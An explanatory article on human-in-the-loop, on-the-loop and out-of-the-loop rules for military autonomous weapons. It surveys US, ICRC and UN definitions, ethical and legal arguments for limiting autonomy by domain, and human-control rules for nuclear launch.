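# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military robots and limits on robotic autonomy by domain

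## What a human in the loop is

A human-in-the-loop requirement forbids a machine from taking a specified action until a person approves it. For military robots, that action is nearly always the use of force. A drone under such a rule may fly itself to an area, search it and mark a vehicle on the operator's screen, but it may not attack the vehicle until a person approves. Two related terms describe looser arrangements. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans "out of the loop", the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop the individual action.

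The current debate over such rules for weapons took shape in late 2012 and early 2013. *Losing Humanity*, published by Human Rights Watch in November 2012, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The first US policy on the subject, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), is dated 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported a week later that the policy aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to strike unintended targets. The US policy standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the required human involvement vary with the weapon and its use.

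Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed a rival standard called "meaningful human control", under which a person must have real influence over each attack and not only a formal role. The group published a paper on UK policy towards "killer robots" in April 2013, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit it with putting the term at the centre of the debate. Several governments took an interest at once. The phrase is easy to understand, and it is vague enough that states with opposed positions can all use it. Because of that vagueness, Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box" in 2019. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on binding rules.

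### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. Armed forces divide it in different ways, but seven steps are enough to show where a human takes part: find, identify, track, select, approve, fire and assess.

Suppose a brigade is looking for an enemy missile launcher. A sensor detects something warm under the trees. A person or a program identifies it as a launcher rather than a lorry, and tracks it as it drives off. The next step is selection, which means choosing this launcher, out of everything in view, as the target to attack. The remaining steps are approving the attack, firing, and assessing what the weapon hit and whether the target needs a second shot.

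| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, identify, track | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person, perhaps from a machine's suggestions | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Nobody; the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it | Nobody |
| Fire | Person or machine | Machine, with a person able to halt it | Machine |
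| Assess | Person or machine | Person or machine | Person or machine |

A person is in the loop when they select and approve the targets, even if a machine does most of the rest. Under the current edition of the US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator must still decide what to engage, though this may be a single decision after a long automatic search.

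"In the loop" therefore covers very different jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a finer scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels of control, three of which put a person in the loop. At the highest level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a human can only approve or refuse it. The remaining two levels are supervision with a veto, and no human involvement after activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require a person to choose the target. They would accept bare approval only as an exception, for instance where planners have already chosen the target and the operator has to confirm that nothing on the ground has changed. The US definitions don't distinguish between choosing a target and approving one, so an operator who approves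 a target that software has pointed out seems to count as having selected it.

### Four weapons on the scale

The clearest example of a human in the loop is the pilot of a remotely piloted drone. The pilot sits at a ground station, uses the aircraft's cameras to search, decides what to attack and releases the weapon. As the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out, such a drone may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator, so an uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily an autonomous weapon.

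Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon to its target over the last stretch of flight without the operator's commands. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it has a target). Operators flew it until the final dive, when it could keep pursuing the selected target even if the radio link failed. The operator was in the loop because they approved the target beforehand, but they could not call the munition back once the link was gone.

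A warship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop. The gun's radar detects an incoming missile, the system checks the missile's speed and direction, and the gun fires, while a sailor watches and can stop the engagement. The Department of Defense calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

From the early 1990s, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself. Its crew choose where and when to launch it, but which radar it attacks depends on which ones are transmitting. Just Security judges that it was "arguably" an autonomous weapon under the US definition, and the case against that seems weak.

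These four weapons are not ordered by technical sophistication. The Harpy is more than thirty years old. The quadcopters Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 had computer vision that could identify and rank targets, and they could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. But Ukrainian operators made the final choice of target on their screens, so the much newer weapon had a human in the loop.

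### Who selects the target

Under the current Department of Defense directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The current edition replaced the 2012 edition's "human operator" with "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised text also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

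The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the loop labels: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones a human out of the loop. Under the directive, supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon, so the ship's gun is an autonomous weapon even while a sailor is ready to switch it off.

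The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same test. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, it strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signal of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

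Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, so a weapon can be autonomous without it. Under the ICRC's definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. The US directive, however, excludes mines from its scope. Conversely, a drone that uses machine learning is not an autonomous weapon if the software only navigates, or only locks on to a target that a person has already picked. AI still matters to the wider argument because it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

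The distinction depends on what "select" means. If an operator could select "all enemy radars" and send a weapon to find them, the Harpy would be semi-autonomous and the distinction would no longer hold. The Department of Defense rules this out in its glossary, which defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class or a particular model of tank. The Geneva talks have moved in the same direction. In a September 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript, delegates were told that a weapon stays within the draft definition if it picks its own targets from a category or class.

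In one hard case, a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, because the commander selected the formation but the drones would have to judge which tanks had belonged to it.

Diplomats have also argued over which functions belong in the definition. An earlier Geneva draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a 2025 dispute over the word "identify". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the Geneva expert group, now uses "identify, select, and engage". The extra word could narrow the class, since a state might argue that its weapon is not covered if a person does the identifying.

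### Why the labels are not legal categories

A weapon can move between categories without a change to its hardware. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which is a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. The US directive allows for weapons with both modes.

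Sometimes the difference between a semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one is only in how crews use it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on and searches for one. The Department of Defense classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected. If a crew fires the same missile carelessly into a crowded area, it may select a target the operator did not choose.

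This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which category a weapon was in when it struck. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

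The labels also have no legal force of their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of these weapons. The US definitions apply only for the purposes of the directive, where they help determine which weapons need extra approval from senior officials. These definitions may change soon, because the White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*).

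What binds every weapon, whatever its label, is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate:

- **Distinction:** the parties to a conflict must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
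- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan and carry out attacks must take feasible steps to protect civilians.

Having a human in the loop does not by itself determine whether an attack is lawful. An operator who knowingly approves a missile strike on a bus full of civilians violates the rule of distinction. It may be lawful, however, for a ship's gun to shoot down a missile over open sea without anyone approving the shot.

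A person's position in the loop affects when they must make the legal judgment. An operator in the loop can judge a specific target at the time of the strike. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC reasons that the attack begins at activation because that is the last point at which a human can assess it, though it acknowledges that others define an "attack" differently.

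### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. For example, it may search drone video and intercepted calls to produce a list of buildings, and an officer then picks one for a crewed aircraft to bomb. The software does much of the finding and identifying and influences the selection, but it does not apply force, so the ICRC treats such tools separately from autonomous weapons.

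The separation is sound as a definition, but it still permits a lot of machine influence. An officer who accepts every item on the list is in the loop under all the definitions above. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on parts of the kill chain before and after anyone aims a weapon. It warns that definitions built around the single weapon will come under strain as armed forces link weapons, sensors and planning software into one network. If an armed force removed the officer and fed the list straight to a weapon, the combined system would select and engage targets without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS draft refers to a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", which looks broad enough to cover such a system.

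## Why autonomy is restricted in some domains and not in others

A warship's close-in gun and a robot that picks out people to shoot in a city street are both autonomous weapons under the US definition, but people react to them very differently. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, note that the campaigners who called for a ban in 2012 did not extend it to Aegis and Patriot, two air-defence systems that US forces had run under human supervision for years. Reactions differ because the domains differ, where a domain is the task a robot performs and the setting in which it performs it. Six arguments support restrictions on military robots. Each is stronger in some domains than in others, and each faces serious objections.

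### Contextual judgment

The main legal argument concerns distinction and proportionality:

1. Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and must weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage.
2. Both tasks can require a reading of the particular situation that machines cannot provide.
3. Therefore a machine should not attack until a person has judged the target.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a fearful civilian and a threatening combatant, whom a soldier can tell apart only by understanding their intentions. *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2020) adds that fighters often hide among civilians and dress like them, so a soldier may have to rely on body language, gestures and tone of voice.

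Proportionality is harder still. US forces already have a method for estimating how many civilians a strike will kill, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the building's materials and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, think a machine could run that calculation. But the method doesn't measure the military advantage that those deaths must be weighed against. Even if a strike on a command post would kill five civilians in either case, it brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to assess that advantage by themselves.

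They reply that the conclusion doesn't follow even if machines lack this judgment, because whether an attack is lawful depends on both the weapon and its setting. They give the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all may lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert or a warship far from shipping routes. It would need a geographical limit to keep it in such areas, and arguably a time limit too, since civilians could enter them later.

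Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that people still exercise judgment, but at an earlier stage. Someone might program a weapon to attack a tank only if the attack is expected to kill no more than one civilian. A commander who thinks even one civilian death would be too many on a given day does not launch it. Programmers could also set a threshold for doubt. The weapon would lower its estimate of the probability that a target is a combatant if the target is the size of a child, raise it if the target fires a rifle, and not fire if the estimate is below a set level.

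This reply defeats the case for banning every autonomous weapon, but Schmitt and Thurnher concede most of what the critics want for cities. They say that an autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for urban areas would be unlawful if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. They also accept that judgments made in advance become outdated, and that a launch generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs on old settings. The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom they criticise, thought the lawful uses so rare that the weapons would be useless. The long service of naval guns and the Harpy suggests he was wrong.

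### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The bombing is not a mistake. The machine knows what it is doing and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs as follows:

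1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for a machine that learns and acts in ways they could not predict. The commander did not order the crime, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
3. Therefore it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect owed to an enemy. He argues that if nobody will answer for a death, the attacker has treated the victim like vermin, and the victim's family cannot learn who killed their relative or why. He accepts that accidents happen in war without anyone being responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this normal. He thinks anti-personnel mines have the same fault.

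Military lawyers cite command responsibility to argue that someone can be prosecuted for an autonomous weapon's actions, since a person decides how to program it and when to launch it. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they mix with soldiers has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who ordered the attack, or knew of it and failed to stop it, is also guilty.

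Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make the moral case for the same reply by comparing robots to child soldiers, as Sparrow also does. A child may be competent enough that the killing is partly their own act, but not enough to bear full blame. Simpson and Müller say this leaves no gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony abducted and armed children for the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, knowing what would probably follow, so he and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings. Those who deploy a nearly autonomous robot would be responsible for its killings in the same way. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check".

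Command responsibility works well when the commander could have foreseen the harm. Docherty argues that convicting a commander who could not have foreseen it would be legally difficult and arguably unfair. If someone accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does, the victim's family would at least have a person to hold responsible, but it is hard to see how that agreement makes it fair to punish someone for an act they could not have predicted.

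Simpson and Müller argue that a technology can be permissible even if nobody is to blame for some of its failures. If engineers build a bridge to the proper standard and it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths are nobody's fault, because the resources needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". In their view, the moral question about robots is whether that level distributes risk fairly, not whether somebody is responsible for every death.

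The responsibility argument is strong against a machine whose behaviour the commander cannot predict in the setting where they use it, but weak against a naval gun. Sparrow agrees that weapons that merely pursue a target without further control raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He also accepts that having a human approve each lethal attack would solve the responsibility problem, but only in the short to medium term, because the military reasons for building robots are also reasons to stop waiting for that approval.

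### Dignity

The next argument would hold even if robots were accurate and somebody always answered for them:

1. Whoever decides to kill a person must be able to recognise what a human life is worth.
2. A machine cannot.
3. Therefore a machine that selects people as targets violates their dignity, even in a lawful attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) describes a second version, in which the wrong lies in how the decision to kill is made. On this version, a lethal decision cannot be justified without human reflection. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people cannot delegate justice to an automated procedure. Docherty objects in particular to weapons that represent people by data such as weight, heat or sound, even when those people are combatants.

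The obvious reply is that victims of other weapons fare no better. An artillery crew may never see the people its shells kill, and pilots routinely fire at aircraft beyond visual range. Shany and Shereshevsky oppose fully autonomous weapons but find this a real difficulty. It is unclear how a soldier's decision to fire at coordinates sent by a distant headquarters differs morally from the decision of people who program a robot and send it against a lawful target.

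A defender of the dignity argument can say that somebody at least chose the coordinates. That would condemn landmines, which Sparrow is willing to do, but it would also cast doubt on shelling a wood when the gunners don't know who is in it, and few people call that an affront to dignity in itself. The dignity argument seems the weakest of the six as a basis for a general rule. At most it supports a limit on weapons that target people, because it doesn't apply when the target is a missile.

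### Deception and testing

An army that wants to trust a robot will test it first. The difficulty is that an enemy can respond to what the robot does:

1. A test shows how a machine behaves under conditions that the testers chose.
2. In war the enemy sets many of the conditions, and looks for those in which the machine fails.
3. Therefore good results in peacetime are weak evidence of good behaviour in war, and a person should check the target.

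Suppose a program correctly identifies 99 out of 100 vehicles on a test range and fails on one because of a rare combination of paint and shadow. Its 1 per cent error rate holds only while that combination remains rare. An enemy who discovers the combination can paint every vehicle that way, and the error rate on those vehicles may then approach 100 per cent.

The risk to civilians also depends on the kind of deception. If soldiers disguise themselves as civilians, a cautious robot holds its fire and the army loses a target. But if the enemy makes a bus look like a troop carrier to the robot's sensors, the robot may kill the passengers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, contrasts the sky, which has little clutter, with a war-damaged street full of rubble, unpredictable civilians and camouflaged fighters. A child crouching by that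 street may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have pretended to be civilians for centuries, sometimes successfully, and nobody has called rifles or crewed aircraft unlawful because of it. They add that a ban on weapons that an enemy can fool would reward the enemy for fooling them. Testers can also have a team play the enemy and try to deceive the machine.

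The comparison with soldiers is fair only up to a point, because testers can include only the tricks they think of, and a trick that works on one copy of a program is likely to work on the others. Soldiers differ from one another and may stop to ask a question. Human approval can also fail, since an operator who sees only the misleading sensor image may approve the attack on the bus. The argument therefore supports giving the operator some independent information about the target, rather than just an approval button.

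### Repeated errors and escalation

1. Copies of one program share its faults, and they can act faster than people can follow.
2. One fault can therefore cause many wrongful attacks, or set off a chain of attacks and counterattacks, before anyone intervenes.
3. Therefore a person should approve attacks, at least where a mistake could be repeated widely or could widen a war.

Giving many robots the same program can make a large number of wrongful attacks more likely, even if the average number stays the same. If 1,000 soldiers each face one doubtful target and each have an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly firing, about 10 will fire wrongly, and more than 20 would be very rare. If 1,000 robots run the same program and the whole risk comes from a single fault they all share, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fires wrongly and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average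 is 10 in both cases. With *n* machines and an error probability *p*, the variance rises from *np*(1 − *p*) to *n*²*p*(1 − *p*), so here the standard deviation rises from about 3 wrongful attacks to about 100. Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes.

One concern about autonomous weapons is how quickly they could escalate a conflict. If two states posted autonomous interceptors along a border and a stray drone triggered one, the other side's machines could detect the launch and fire back, and both governments would learn of the battle only after it had begun. Requiring a person to approve each launch would give someone a chance to question whether the first detection was real. Schmitt and Thurnher expect combat to become too fast for human operators, and quote a US Air Force plan's forecast of decision cycles lasting microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. They see this as a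 reason for autonomy, because a slower force loses the initiative, but the same speed raises the fear that nobody could stop a crisis.

The best answer to the argument is that approval of every shot is only one safeguard among several. Designers can limit how many times a weapon fires, how far it travels and how long it stays active, and can make it stop after an unexpected result. Human armies also repeat errors, since one false report can lead a whole battalion to attack the wrong village. Engineers can correct a software fault in every copy once they find it. This answer seems good enough for a gun with a limited magazine that guards a single ship, but it is much less reassuring for the border, because neither state can see what limits the other has programmed.

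### Refusal and mercy

Shany and Shereshevsky grant their opponents a great deal. They assume that robots will follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and object to them anyway:

1. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to.
2. A soldier can decline to shoot for any reason, up to the last moment. A robot that attacks whatever meets its criteria cannot.
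3. Therefore replacing soldiers with robots removes a restraint on killing that the law leaves room for but does not itself impose.

Shany and Shereshevsky worry that machines could use all the force the law permits, all the time, against every lawful target, whereas soldiers use it selectively. Their central example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Killing him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not fire, partly because a man in that position seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". Human Rights Watch has a political version of the worry, that a dictator could send robots against his own people without fearing that the troops would turn on him.

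The standard reply is that soldiers who are free to spare people may also murder them. Schmitt and Thurnher cite Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur as places where human emotion led to atrocities. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this reply by valuing choice itself, whatever feeling lies behind it. They say it matters for both soldiers that the outcome is still open. This may be right about the experience of war, but anyone counting lives still has to weigh the prisoners soldiers kill in anger against the men they let go.

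A better reply is to reject the second premise, because a robot need not use all the force the law allows. Armies already give soldiers rules of engagement stricter than the law, and Schmitt and Thurnher expect them to set strict thresholds for robots too. Programmers might, for example, tell a robot to ignore fleeing soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that robots able to copy human restraint would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. They also concede that a dramatic fall in deaths and suffering could outweigh their case.

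Their argument does not go as far as requiring a human in the loop. Their definition of meaningful human control includes a human on the loop, because a supervisor who has time to stop an attack can also show mercy. In another respect, the argument requires more than a human-in-the-loop rule. Orwell held his fire partly because he could see the man holding up his trousers, and an operator who approves a symbol on a map is just as free to show mercy but sees much less that might prompt it.

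### Would robots obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the view that robots could make war less cruel. According to Simpson and Müller, he holds that deploying them is justified as long as fewer people die than when humans fight. Robots feel no fear or anger and do not need to protect themselves. Schmitt and Thurnher take from Arkin the idea that a robot could hold its fire until someone shoots at it, or sacrifice itself to find out whether a person is a combatant. That would remove much of the doubt that leads frightened soldiers to shoot civilians.

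Human soldiers make terrible errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they thought was diving to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. US investigators said that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Ramos describes his own error in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to fire when the evidence from radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team agreed. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

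These cases show how people fail, but not that a robot would have done better. The computers on the *Vincennes* had the altitude right, but measuring altitude is much easier than recognising an airliner. In Afghanistan every source available to Ramos agreed, so a machine unaffected by stress might also have fired on the same information. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat. That suggests Arkin's robot can only be compared fairly with a soldier who has the same sensors and warnings.

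To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare robots, soldiers, and soldiers with machine support in similar settings, against opponents who are free to invent tricks. They would need to count wrongful attacks per encounter, including encounters in which nobody fired, and independent investigators would have to establish who the victims were. They should also count failures to stop real attackers, because otherwise a robot that never fired would get the best score.

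A study to show that a robot rarely makes wrongful attacks would have to be large. If the robot makes none in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it errs less than once in 1,000 encounters would therefore take about 3,000 error-free encounters, and the result would hold only while the software and the enemy's methods stayed the same. Such testing looks feasible for missile defence, where engineers can replay recorded radar tracks many times, but it may never be feasible for house-to-house fighting.

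Even if the robots clearly did better, that would answer the argument from contextual judgment only in the settings tested, and the argument from deception only in part. It would not show who should be held responsible for the remaining deaths, or whether the possibility of mercy is worth some loss in accuracy. Arkin thinks the number of deaths decides the question. Simpson and Müller also think some killer robots are permissible, but they deny that reducing total deaths is enough, because a weapon can do that and still put particular people at unfair risk.

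### Five features of a domain

The parts of these arguments that survive their replies point to five features that can justify a limit on autonomy.

The first considerations are how severe the harm is and whether it can be reversed. A killing cannot be undone, so any check has to come before it, whereas a radar jammed by a robot works again when the jamming stops. The 2012 US policy reflected this difference. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, it allowed autonomous weapons to use non-lethal measures such as electronic attack against equipment, but required approval from senior officials for most other uses.

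A machine is also more likely to make mistakes when it faces an adversary, who, unlike bad weather, will look for its weaknesses. Mistakes are more likely in unstructured settings too, where the machine will meet people, objects and behaviour that its designers did not foresee. Ramos accepts that lethal autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground.

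The fourth feature is the time available for a person to act. Docherty lists enough time to deliberate as an element of meaningful human control. Requiring approval does little harm when the operator has ten minutes and a working radio link, but it may get the crew killed when a missile is seconds from hitting their ship.

The last factor is whether the people at risk have consented. Simpson and Müller note that a risk is especially hard to justify to people who have not agreed to it and gain nothing from it. Sailors behind a defensive gun benefit from its speed and arguably accept its dangers, but passengers on a passing airliner do neither. Consent does little to distinguish one battlefield from another, since civilians rarely agree to a war in their town. It matters more when comparing military robots with civilian ones, because a surgical patient, for example, can agree to a risk.

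| Robot and task | Harm from an error | Adversary | Setting | Time for approval | Consent | Limit the features favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that jams enemy radars | Mostly temporary | Yes | Varies | Varies | No | Limits on area and duration |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles at sea | Deaths, if it hits an aircraft | Yes | Open | Seconds | Crew only | Human on the loop |
| Munition that hunts tanks in remote desert | Deaths | Yes | Open, while civilians stay away | Often minutes | No | Approval if the link allows it; otherwise tight limits on area and duration |
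| Robot that targets people in a city | Deaths | Yes | Crowded and changeable | Seconds to minutes | No | Approval of each target |

The features play different roles rather than adding up to a score. Severity determines how certain anyone should be before the robot acts. The adversary and the setting affect whether the robot can reach that certainty alone, and the available time affects whether a person can help it. Consent affects who may be exposed to the remaining risk.

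Lack of time is a good reason to let a naval gun fire without human approval, because its designers can expect it to tell a fast, low missile from most other things over open sea. It does not justify letting a robot fire without approval in a crowded street. If nobody has time to check the target there, the army should have the robot hold its fire or not send it. If lack of time were enough on its own, any force could avoid the approval requirement by building faster weapons.

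### Domain rules and the alternatives

Lawmakers could instead write one rule for every robot. Docherty proposes something close to this for the use of force: a general duty to maintain meaningful human control in both war and policing. This duty has an advantage over a list of domains because it applies to conduct rather than to a particular technology, so it would also cover weapons not yet conceived and leave fewer loopholes.

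A general duty of human control is hard to apply. If a person must approve every harmful act, a ship cannot defend itself against a missile, and a car would need its driver's approval before braking hard enough that it might injure its passengers. The duty is workable if "control" can mean approval in one domain and supervision or a time limit in another, but officials must then decide which form suits each domain, and they will need something like the five features to do so. A general duty is therefore more useful as a principle behind domain rules than as a substitute for them.

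A pure performance standard would ignore the domain and allow any robot that does a task at least as well as people. Schmitt and Thurnher lean this way when they say that the law may not hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and that it requires reasonable conduct, not perfection. Simpson and Müller describe how regulators apply such a standard to medicines. Regulators license a malaria drug as a type after weighing its rate of side effects across many patients against the protection it gives, so one patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is unacceptable. They could license robots in the same way, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them safer.

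In war this approach has three weaknesses:

- The measured error rate may not hold once an enemy starts looking for the machine's faults.
- An average can hide a small chance of a very large disaster, as with the 1,000 robots that share one fault.
- A total does not show who dies. Suppose robots reduced the deaths in a battle from 20 to 15, but the dead were now 5 soldiers and 10 civilians instead of 15 soldiers and 5 civilians. The robots would pass a test based on total deaths, and the civilians would have good reason to object.

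A more careful standard could count civilian deaths separately and penalise rare disasters. It would still depend on knowing the error rate, which is least certain where errors would do the most harm.

Domain rules rely on facts that are easier to check in advance. An officer can usually find out whether a robot is going to the open sea or into a town, even without knowing its error rate against next month's decoys. But these rules are somewhat crude. A rule that requires human approval in cities would still apply even if robots became better than soldiers there, and it could then lead to avoidable deaths. The most defensible approach is probably to set a default level of human control for each domain, require good test results before a robot may operate with less control in that domain, and relax the default when strong evidence supports it.

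Conditions within a domain also change while weapons are active. A desert road may be empty when planners study it and full of refugees two days later, and a retreating tank column may drive into a village. Schmitt and Thurnher would confine the weapon to its area of operation through its range and endurance or through limits programmed before launch. Those measures can keep a munition from reaching the village, but they don't protect refugees who have entered the area where it is already searching for targets.

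## Human control rules for nuclear launch, vehicles, aircraft, surgery and police robots

A US president must personally order a nuclear strike and an airliner needs two pilots, but a robotaxi in San Francisco can carry passengers without a driver. The five features of a domain (severity, an adversary, the setting, the time available and consent) explain much of this variation. Other causes include union pressure, public anger and the way agencies approve new devices. The rules also differ in force, from permits that an agency can withdraw to promises between leaders that nobody enforces.

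### Nuclear launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and other people must carry out the order. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, for instance, two officers must turn their keys together. People are therefore in the loop for both the decision and its execution, a practice much older than concerns about AI.

The formal commitments on AI are recent and weak. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The readout doesn't define human control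 or give either country a way to check on the other.

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when people carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy also covers how the weapons function and how crews check that a message really comes from their commanders. But it prohibits nothing, and no agency is responsible for enforcing it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure.

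Congress may enact a binding ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had wanted such a ban since 2023, but the committee's text would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill had not become law by 17 November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that the House had passed its own defence bill, the Senate had not taken up the committee's version, and staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills will expire unless Congress enacts a final one before 3 January 2027.

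In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

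The United States voted against a resolution on human control of nuclear systems about a year after affirming the principle with China. It may have done so because the resolution applies to the whole network that carries information and orders, whereas Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes a US complaint about a "global governance regime", but the delegation was objecting to a companion resolution on military AI in general.

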